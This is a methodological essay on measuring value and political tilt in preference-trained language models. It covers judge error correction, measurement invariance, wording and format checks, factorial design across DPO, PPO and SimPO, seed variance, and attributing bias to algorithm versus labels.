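Value maps use dimensions found in survey data instead of a single left–right scale. The best-known map, which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, has the two scales used in the Community Alignment study: traditional–secular and survival–self-expression. Zero on such a map is normally the average of the people surveyed, so adding several religious countries would make all the others look more secular. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by comparing each model's answer with a balanced answer to the same prompt, so their zero point depends on what they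 consider balanced.

With a word list, such as the dictionary of agency and communion words that Christian and colleagues used, the zero point depends on which words each side contains. An English list can include both "freedom" and "liberty", but German has one word, *Freiheit*, for both. A model's preference for freedom would then count twice in English and once in German. Comparing two models on the same list removes the need for a true zero point, but the size of the gap between them still depends on the words.

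Model judges are usually aligned models, so they may have the bias that the experimenter wants to measure. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of individualism in chatbot advice, warns that both of its judges were trained with RLHF and may share the individualist bias of the models they scored.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested its judges on one left-leaning text, one right-leaning text and one balanced text. The judges were versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, chosen because their own politics differed. On a scale from -100 (right) to +100 (left), the texts received average scores of 50.1, -62.3 and 15.5, so the judges rated the balanced text as moderately left-leaning. Seven of the eight models in the study scored between 24.8 and 38.6. Moving the zero point to 15.5 would leave all seven on the left but cut their lean by 40% to 63%. One text is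 too little evidence for such a correction, since the text itself may have leaned left. But if the judges were at fault, comparing them with one another would not have revealed it, because their scores for this text differed very little.

### A judge that makes more errors on one side

Suppose half of a model's answers support the death penalty and half oppose it. The judge correctly labels 91% of the supportive answers but only 80% of the opposing ones, labeling the rest as the opposite view. Out of 100 answers, it labels 55.5 as supportive, made up of 45.5 that are supportive and 10 that are opposing. The measured tilt is therefore +0.11, even though the true tilt is zero.

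The two rates are the lowest and highest judge accuracies in the Community Alignment study, which covered different languages and values rather than support and opposition. An overall figure, such as the 92% agreement between judge and humans that Bhatia and colleagues reported, cannot rule out a tilt created by the judge, because the errors could all fall on one side.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Write s for the true share of supportive answers, a for the judge's accuracy on supportive answers and b for its accuracy on opposing ones. Then

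reported share = s × a + (1 - s) × (1 - b).

In terms of tilt, this becomes

reported tilt = (a + b - 1) × true tilt + (a - b).

In the example, the judge multiplies every tilt by 0.71 and adds 0.11.

If a and b are the same in every arm, subtracting the starting tilt removes the added 0.11 but not the multiplication by 0.71. Suppose mirrored labels move the neutral starting model to true tilts of +0.40 and -0.40. The judge's scores are then +0.394 and -0.174. Half the difference between them is 0.284 instead of 0.40, so the experiment understates the effect of the labels.

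The cancellation fails on the log-odds scale. If mirrored labels take the same model to 95% and 5% support, the judge reports 87.5% and 23.6%. Half the sum of the log-odds is 0.38, and the starting model's log-odds are 0.22, which leaves a false remainder of 0.16. The experimenter should therefore correct the shares before converting them, using

true share = (reported share + b - 1) / (a + b - 1).

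This turns 55.5% back into 50%. To estimate a and b, people have to label a sample of the answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with accuracies of 90% and 70%, it takes about 200 labelled answers to estimate the true share to within a range narrower than ten percentage points, no matter how many answers the judge scores.

### When the error does not cancel

Training methods also change how a model writes, which can change the judge's accuracy. Suppose two algorithms both produce models that are evenly split, but one makes opposing answers long and hedged, and the judge's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 70%. Measured support is then 60.5% for that model and 55.5% for the other. The five-point difference comes only from style, but it looks like an effect of the algorithm on the model's values. Length can also affect the result more directly if the judge picks between two answers.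 *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour longer answers more than people do.

A judge that misreads neutral answers or refusals can also create a false difference between algorithms. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability that Bhatia and colleagues' model gave a neutral answer on climate change fell by 0.24 with SimPO, 0.18 with PPO and 0.10 with DPO. If a judge mistook 15% of neutral answers for support, it would overstate the DPO model's support by about two percentage points more than the SimPO model's.

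Errors like these can reverse a result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but two model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. The quantity a + b - 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 and 0.18 for the two judges on Gemma's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

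Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. A method that used separate human labels for each model, and relied less on the judge when it was inaccurate, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points. An experimenter should therefore have people label answers from every arm and report the judge's accuracy on each side separately. Raw scores can still mislead when those accuracies are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the judges' quality did not differ significantly from one model to the other, yet the raw scores put Gemma about four points behind.

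### Two tests of whether scores are comparable

Psychologists met this problem long before language models, when they wanted to compare men with women or speakers of different languages. A test has measurement invariance if respondents with the same underlying trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a standard model of how a trait produces answers:

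answer to an item = intercept + loading × trait + noise.

An item's loading is how strongly it reflects the trait, and its intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Metric invariance requires only that the loadings be the same in both groups. Comparing average scores requires the intercepts to match too.

In an experiment on value tilt, the groups are the training arms. If a DPO model and a PPO model are equally disposed to support the death penalty, they should get the same score. But if DPO had made its model more likely to agree with any statement, the intercepts would differ, and so would the scores, despite the equal disposition.

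*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines differential item functioning in exams as occurring when students of equal ability from different groups have systematically different chances of answering a single item correctly. For values, the comparison is between models with equal overall tilt. Suppose two models support the death penalty equally often across 40 questions, but on a question about whether the state should "execute murderers", one supports it 20% of the time and the other 45%. One model may have learned to avoid the word "execute". The experimenter should reword or drop the question in every arm.

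Showing conventional differential item functioning requires adjusting for the underlying trait, not just finding a difference in raw answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared models' answers to the same items in Chinese and English without this adjustment, so it did not treat the differences as conventional differential item functioning.

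Measurement invariance is harder to test than differential item functioning. Researchers estimate loadings from how answers vary between respondents, and an experiment with two trained models has only two respondents. Training each arm with several random seeds adds respondents, but they will be very similar to one another. To check for differential item functioning, the experimenter can sample hundreds of answers to each question. The exam study flagged items on which the difference between groups was significant and exceeded 0.6 in log-odds.

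### Wording and order

The first check is to word each item in both directions, as with the held-out topics. This also measures how strongly a model tends to agree. Suppose a model gives a 4, on a 1-to-5 agreement scale, to both "The state should keep the death penalty" and "The state should abolish the death penalty". Half the difference between the two answers is zero, so the model has no lean on the issue. Half the sum is 4, which is one point above the midpoint of 3, so its tendency to agree is one point.

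Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this calculation to the answers that 56 models and about 21,000 people gave to the same personality questionnaire. People who agreed more with the items worded one way agreed less with those worded the other way, with correlations from -0.69 to -0.82. Models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with the other (+0.61 to +0.81). Five of the models gave the same number to every item. A tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. This tendency was weaker in commercial models but still present.

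These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not mean that most of any one model's score is bias. The models' personality scores were also close together, so there was little other variation between them. The study covered personality and attitudes to risk, not political values. Even so, preference training could easily change a model's tendency to agree as well as its values.

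The second check is to shuffle the answer options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options and, in a separate test, varied whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its full text. Neither change affected the meaning of the questions, but the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a format change could look like a cultural difference.

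Each question should also start a new conversation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' answers shifted by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards socially desirable traits as the models were shown more questionnaire items.

### Forced choices and free text

The third check compares forced choices with free text. The classic study, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), examined the Political Compass Test, an online test with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each has four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. In ten of the twelve earlier papers that used the test on language models, the models were told to pick an option.

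Without an instruction to choose, the ten models in the study often did not. Three of the four GPT models never chose, and even the most compliant model did not choose on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 answers that made no choice, 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore removed many neutral answers.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write about the propositions, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. Because of how the propositions are worded, these changes also affected the political result. On economic questions, about two-thirds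 of GPT-3.5's changes and 70% of Mistral's were from a left-leaning answer in multiple choice to a right-leaning one in free text.

These models are old, but a neutral option can make a large difference in a newer one. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. With a four-point scale that had no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as an earlier study had found. With a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The forced choices may still matter if a developer uses the model in a system that has to rank people, but they are poor evidence of what it would write in a normal conversation. Allowing neutral answers is the safest choice for an experiment on value tilt.

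### Other languages and other judges

The fourth check is to repeat the test in other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that models leaned less towards secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some leaned towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. The models may really express different values in Hindi, or the translated items and the judge may work differently in that language.

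Translation can change an item even when the question has a correct answer. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant differential functioning relative to English in 48% of the items on a mathematics benchmark and 32% on a test of general knowledge, averaged over languages. Judges may also be less reliable in languages with little training data. *JuICE* (2026) cites evidence that they often give middling scores in these languages, so a model could look neutral in Swahili only because the judge understood Swahili poorly. Human speakers of each language should therefore label some answers before the experimenter compares tilts between languages.

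The fifth check is to change the judge, preferably to one from a different model family than any of the trained models. *Poli-Bias* (2026) did this in a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts. Claude and then GLM-4.7 scored the same pairs of responses, and both also scored some pairs with the countries' names hidden. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference, which is good evidence that these judges did not favour particular countries. Hiding information from the judge would not work as well for the death penalty, because hiding which side an answer takes would leave nothing to score.

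Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they may share a bias, as the balanced text in *PoliticsBench* showed. Human readers with different political views are a better comparison.

### Models whose values are known

The last check uses two copies of one model with opposite installed leans. The experimenter runs both through the whole instrument and has people read a sample of their answers. Suppose the readers find that the first model supports the death penalty 90% of the time and the second 10%, so the true tilts are +0.80 and -0.80. The judge from the worked example would report +0.68 and -0.46. These two scores are enough to recover both of the judge's errors. Half their sum is 0.11, the amount the judge adds to every tilt. Half their difference is 0.57, which means the judge also shrinks the true tilt to 0.71 of its size.

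Those errors may be different for models that write in another style, so the experimenter should train two more copies on the same opposing opinions, expressed in longer and more hedged answers. If people find the same split between support and opposition as before but the instrument measures a different tilt, the instrument is responding to style and could produce a false difference between DPO and PPO.

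### The case for keeping surveys

Defenders of surveys can point out that the direction of the results is more stable than their size. When Röttger and colleagues paraphrased the question in ten ways, the positions of GPT-3.5 and Mistral changed a lot but always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political map. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test partly by citing an earlier study that found biases in the same direction with many different tests. It also cites the test's fixed format, which makes it practical to compare many models, and acknowledges that the results describe positions on this test rather than free political reasoning.

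Other evidence suggests that questionnaires measure something systematic. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single underlying dimension explained 47% of the variation between the models. This dimension could reflect a real difference between models, but it could also come from a general tendency to agree or to give socially desirable answers. Items worded in both directions would help separate these explanations.

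A consistent direction of tilt helps show whether chatbots lean left, but it is less useful for finding the cause. That requires comparing the size of the tilt between arms, and the size changes most with wording and format.

Sühr and colleagues object to giving language models any test designed for humans. They compare giving a model a personality test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might display a number although the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. Their objection has less force when the experimenter claims only that a certain share of a model's answers support the death penalty, because that claim does not assume the model has any human-like trait. Khan and colleagues write that their results do not show survey evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods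 in advance, so that nobody can choose the format that gives the preferred result.

Researchers can also make the questions more realistic. *Value Portrait* (2025) builds its items from requests for advice posted on Reddit or sent to the newspaper column Dear Abby, and uses correlations to link each item to particular values. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble what users are likely to ask. If a survey and realistic free-text questions give different results for the same two arms, the free-text result is the better guide to how the chatbots would differ in use.

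## Sizing the experiment and reading its results

Once the instrument passes these checks, the experimenter must decide how many models to train. A tilt may come from the labels, the training method or the base model, so a full experiment trains a model for every combination of the three, which is called a factorial design. Three methods (DPO, PPO and SimPO), two label directions and three base models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) make 18 combinations. Training each one with three random seeds, which set chance features of training such as the order of the examples, brings the total to 54 runs.

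The experiment also requires training supporting models. With three base models and three seeds, it needs nine SFT models as starting points. PPO needs a reward model for every combination of base model, label direction and seed, which adds another 18.

In the calculations below, each run's result is the share of its answers that support the death penalty. If no answers are neutral, a difference of 0.05 in this share is a difference of 0.10 in tilt.

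### Main effects and interactions

A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all settings of the others. For the training method, the experimenter compares the average tilt of the 18 DPO runs with that of the 18 PPO runs. Half the runs in each group used mirrored labels, so any tilt that follows the labels averages out, and the main effect measures only the difference in the remaining tilt.

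Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose DPO produces 80% support with the original labels and 30% with the mirrored ones, while PPO produces 65% and 45%. Both methods average 55%, so the method has no main effect. But switching to the mirrored labels moves the DPO models by 50 points and the PPO models by only 20. Differences in amplification appear in this interaction, so a researcher who reported only main effects would wrongly conclude that the choice of method made no difference.

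Differences in prior retention appear in the interaction between method and base model. If DPO retains more of each base model's starting lean than SimPO does, as the theory predicts, the three base models will end up further apart after DPO than after SimPO.

When compute is short, the experimenter should keep both label directions, because the rest of the analysis depends on them. Dropping SimPO, one of the three seeds, or one of the three base models would each leave 36 runs. Dropping SimPO is reasonable if the dispute is about DPO and PPO, and the comparison between them stays as precise as before. Dropping a seed or a base model leaves 12 runs per method. Of these two, it is better to drop a seed, because with fewer base models it is harder to tell whether a result applies to other models. With only one seed per combination, though, the experimenter could no longer distinguish chance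 from an interaction of all three factors.

Another way to save compute is to train only some of the combinations, but this can produce false effects. Suppose DPO and PPO have identical effects, and mirroring the labels lowers Llama's support from 70% to 30% but Qwen's only from 60% to 40%. An experimenter trains half the combinations, using DPO on Llama with the original labels and on Qwen with the mirrored ones, and PPO on Llama with the mirrored labels and on Qwen with the original ones. The DPO models average 55% support and the PPO models 45%. This ten-point gap looks like a content tilt, but it arises entirely because Llama responds more strongly to the labels than Qwen does.

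### How small a difference the runs can detect

Suppose runs that differ only in their seed vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average of 18 runs then has a standard error of 0.05/√18, or about 0.012. For two methods with n runs each and a seed standard deviation of σ, the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect is

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n).

The first number sets the usual 5% significance level. The second sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of this size, at 80%. With 18 runs per method, the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect is about 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

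Three methods allow three pairwise comparisons, and testing all three makes a false positive more likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers Holm's procedure as one correction. Under this procedure, the most significant of the three comparisons must pass at a level of 1.7% instead of 5%, which raises the detectable difference to about 0.054.

Interactions between method and base model are harder to detect. Testing whether the gap between DPO and PPO is wider for Llama than for Gemma means comparing four averages of only six runs each. The smallest detectable difference between the two gaps is then about 0.11, so a null result rules out only a large interaction.

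Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, uses the same formula with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 16 runs per method, 0.03 takes about 44 and 0.02 takes about 99. Verma also warns that the standard deviation in the formula should be measured across independent runs, not across checkpoints of a single run.

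### Whether 0.05 is a realistic figure

The assumption is plausible for value experiments, since Liu and colleagues found seed standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.076 on a similar scale, with the lowest values for DPO. But the noise depends on the task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between versions of the training data. They then retrained one version with new seeds, and its accuracy across three seeds was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

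Noise can also differ between measurements of the same models. In those three runs, the median length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of answers that lacked the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. An experimenter therefore has to estimate the noise in the value tilt directly, rather than use a figure from an accuracy test.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The factorial design gives a much more precise estimate because every combination contributes to it. If the standard deviation estimated from all 54 runs is 0.05, the interval is about 0.041 to 0.065. This assumes that every combination is equally noisy. If the noise differs between methods, the experimenter can estimate it separately from each method's 18 runs. For the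 same estimate of 0.05, the interval is then about 0.036 to 0.083.

Reducing the noise can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in a compressed four-bit format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds needed from 56 to about seven. But a change to the training set-up may also change the tilt, and the result would then apply to the new set-up rather than the original one.

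### Which parts of training to repeat

Repeating a run with a new seed shows only the variation that comes from the repeated stages. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three runs of a final training stage that all began from one shared model, and cautions that these runs do not measure the variation of the full process. The same would be true of 54 runs that began from only three SFT models, one per base model. If the Llama SFT model leaned towards support by chance, every Llama run would start with that lean.

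With nine SFT models, the experimenter can measure this variation and remove it from the comparison of methods. The experimenter trains all six combinations of method and label direction from each SFT model, then compares DPO with PPO separately for each starting point. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses similar pairing over five seeds, subtracting each seed's score after SFT from its score after DPO. The gains varied between seeds by much less than the average gain.

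Fixing one source of randomness does little to reduce the noise between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the final loss varied among small language models trained from scratch. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. The figures may differ for preference training, which starts from an already trained model, but using the same data order in every run may still leave noise there too.

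Many published comparisons have no repeated runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes independent seeds as uncommon in pretraining comparisons at its scale, and cites two studies of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that trained one model per method. Preference training costs far less than pretraining, so expense is a weaker reason to skip repeated runs.

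### More questions do not replace more runs

Training a second model per method can reduce the error more than asking one model thousands of extra questions, although testing costs less than training. Suppose a run answers 400 questions and its answers split about evenly. The standard error from the limited number of questions is 0.025, which combines with the seed variation of 0.05 to give a total of 0.056. Asking 10,000 questions reduces the total only to 0.050, while a second run with 400 new questions would reduce the error of the average to 0.040.

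The mistake is easy to miss when researchers pool all the answers. Eighteen runs with 400 answers each give 7,200 answers, which would have a standard error of 0.006 if they were independent. The correct figure is about 0.013, because each run leans one way by chance and all its answers share that lean. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls such pooling pseudoreplication and gives the standard correction. If two answers from the same unit have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over n of them is 1 + ρ(n - 1) times as large as it would be for independent answers. Here the unit is a run and ρ is about 0.01, so with 400 answers the factor is about 5, and each run provides as much information as about 80 independent answers.

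The choice of judge creates the same problem, since all the answers share it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in tests of safety and ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. With data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, conventional 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of answers grew, because the extra answers narrowed the interval without correcting the shift caused by the choice of judge.

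Paraphrases of one question are not independent either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. A more general solution is a statistical model with separate terms for questions, runs and base models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends models of this kind. Britain's AI Security Institute has developed a framework called HiBayES for data grouped at several levels like these.

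### What three base models can establish

The standard error of 0.012 reflects only variation between seeds. It indicates how precisely the experiment measures each method on Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but not how the method would behave on a fourth model.

Suppose DPO produces more support than PPO by 0.02 on Llama, 0.05 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen. The average difference is 0.06. For these three base models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.09, so the experimenter can be confident that DPO produced more support than PPO on average. To generalise to other base models, the experimenter must treat the three differences as a sample of three. The interval then runs from -0.05 to 0.17, which includes zero.

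More seeds would not narrow the second interval much, because the three base models would still differ from one another. More base models would narrow it, but they would need to be reasonably independent. Three sizes of Llama, for example, share much of their pretraining data. Statistical software may not warn adequately when there are too few models. *GYROval* notes that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

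### What each pattern of results supports

The experimenter should write down before training which results would count for each explanation. The main patterns are these:

| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The tilt reverses with the labels, by the same amount under every method | The labels determine the direction of the tilt | Whether the tilt is larger than the majority in the labels |
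| The tilt survives the reversal, and its size differs between methods | The method contributes, through a content tilt or by retaining more of the starting lean | Whether the tilt switches sides with a starting model that leans the other way |
| The tilt survives the reversal, and its direction or size differs between base models | Prior retention, or a lean that the reward model inherited | Whether the tilt changes with the policy's base model or the reward model's |
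| The tilt changes with the judge, the wording or the answer format | An error in measurement | Human labels for answers from every arm |
| The tilt grows faster than the majority share | Amplification, with the labels setting the side and the method the size | Whether a different β changes the rate of growth |

Several patterns can occur together. In the earlier example with 80% and 30% support after DPO, most of the tilt reverses with the labels, but the average of 55% means that a small part does not.

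Testing for the last pattern requires more than one majority share. An experimenter could train on sets of labels in which 55%, 60% and 70% favour support, then plot the log-odds of the output against the log-odds of the labels. A slope of 1 means that the model reproduces the differences in its data, and a steeper slope means that it amplifies them. The choice of shares matters because the effect can level off. On questions that the training data did not cover, Liu and colleagues found that their models' agreement with a group rose mainly as the group's share of the data increased from 30% to 70%. An experimenter who compared only 80% and 90% could have concluded that the majority share had no effect.

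Changing the instrument may also alter the size of an effect without removing it. When Liu and colleagues reworded their test prompt in two ways, the range of agreement scores changed by up to 0.15, but the models still amplified the majority. This is good evidence that amplification occurs, but any exact figure for its size is poorly supported.

If two methods show no significant difference, the experiment may simply have been too small to find one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* addresses this with equivalence bounds, which the experimenter sets in advance based on how large a difference would matter. Suppose the experimenter decides that a difference below 0.05 is unimportant, and DPO and PPO differ by 0.01. With 18 runs per method, the 90% interval (the usual one for this test) runs from -0.02 to 0.04. That is within the bounds of ±0.05, so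 the methods count as equivalent. With six runs per method, the interval runs from -0.04 to 0.06, so the experiment can't rule out a difference that matters.

In their work on cognitive biases, Itzhak and colleagues found that models grouped significantly by base model but not by fine-tuning data when each bias had one score. When they used a separate score for each test scenario, the grouping by data also became significant, although it was still weaker. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the data had no effect.

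### Why the algorithm has no fixed percentage

People who argue about value bias often want to know what percentage of it the algorithm causes. If the method and the labels interact, there is no unique answer. The theory of KL-penalised training provides a simple example. With a neutral reference model, these are the shares of supportive answers at the optimum:

| Labels | Matching regulariser | KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
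|---|---|---|
| 50% favour support | 50% | 50% |
| 60% favour support | 60% | 98% |

Suppose a developer moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right, so that support rises by 48 points. If the developer changes the labels first, support rises by 10 points, and changing the algorithm then adds 38, so the algorithm appears to have caused 79% of the rise. If the developer changes the algorithm first, support doesn't change, because there is no majority to amplify. Changing the labels then adds all 48 points, so the algorithm appears to have caused none of the rise.

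Both accounts describe the same four models correctly. The new labels alone add 10 points and the new method alone adds none. The other 38 points appear only when the developer makes both changes, so no measurement can attribute them to either change alone.

A common compromise is the Shapley average, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of changing the factors. In the example, it attributes 29 points (about 60%) to the labels and 19 (about 40%) to the algorithm. This removes the arbitrary choice of order, and the two parts always add up to the total.

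The Shapley average still depends on the starting point. Suppose the developer had started with mirrored labels, of which only 40% favoured support. With those labels, the matching regulariser would give 40% support and the KL penalty would give 2%. Changing the method before the labels would lower support by 38 points, while changing it after them would raise support by 38 points. The algorithm's average contribution would then be zero, although the final model is the same as before and the KL penalty still turns a 60% majority into 98% support.

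The split also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the first Shapley average attributes 55% to the labels and 45% to the algorithm. Some interactions disappear in log-odds. If new labels and a new method each triple the odds of a supportive answer, support goes from 50% to 75% with the first change and to 90% with the second. The second change adds fewer percentage points, but the two are equal in log-odds, whichever comes first. The interaction in the table remains in log-odds, because lowering β multiplies the log-odds that come from the labels instead of adding a fixed amount.

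A developer who wants to repair the model can still work out what each possible change would achieve. Switching to the matching regulariser would reduce support from 98% to 60%, and balancing the labels instead would reduce it to 50%. The two reductions add up to 86 points, more than the original rise of 48, so they can't be shares of that rise.

### A checklist for published claims

- Did the researchers reverse an input while keeping the method fixed, or did they only compare checkpoints from successive stages?
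- Did they count how many labels the reversal changed before they trained on them?
- If they compared methods, did every method learn from the same prompts, responses and labels?
- Did they measure the tilt of the starting model, and repeat the experiment with one that leaned the other way?
- How many training runs does each figure average, and which stages did the researchers repeat with new seeds?
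- Do the error bars treat each run as one observation, or do they count every answer separately?
- Does the tilt remain with a different judge, with reworded questions and in free text?
- If the claim is that a factor has no effect, how large an effect could the experiment have missed?
- If the claim gives a percentage due to the algorithm, which starting point, order and scale produced it?
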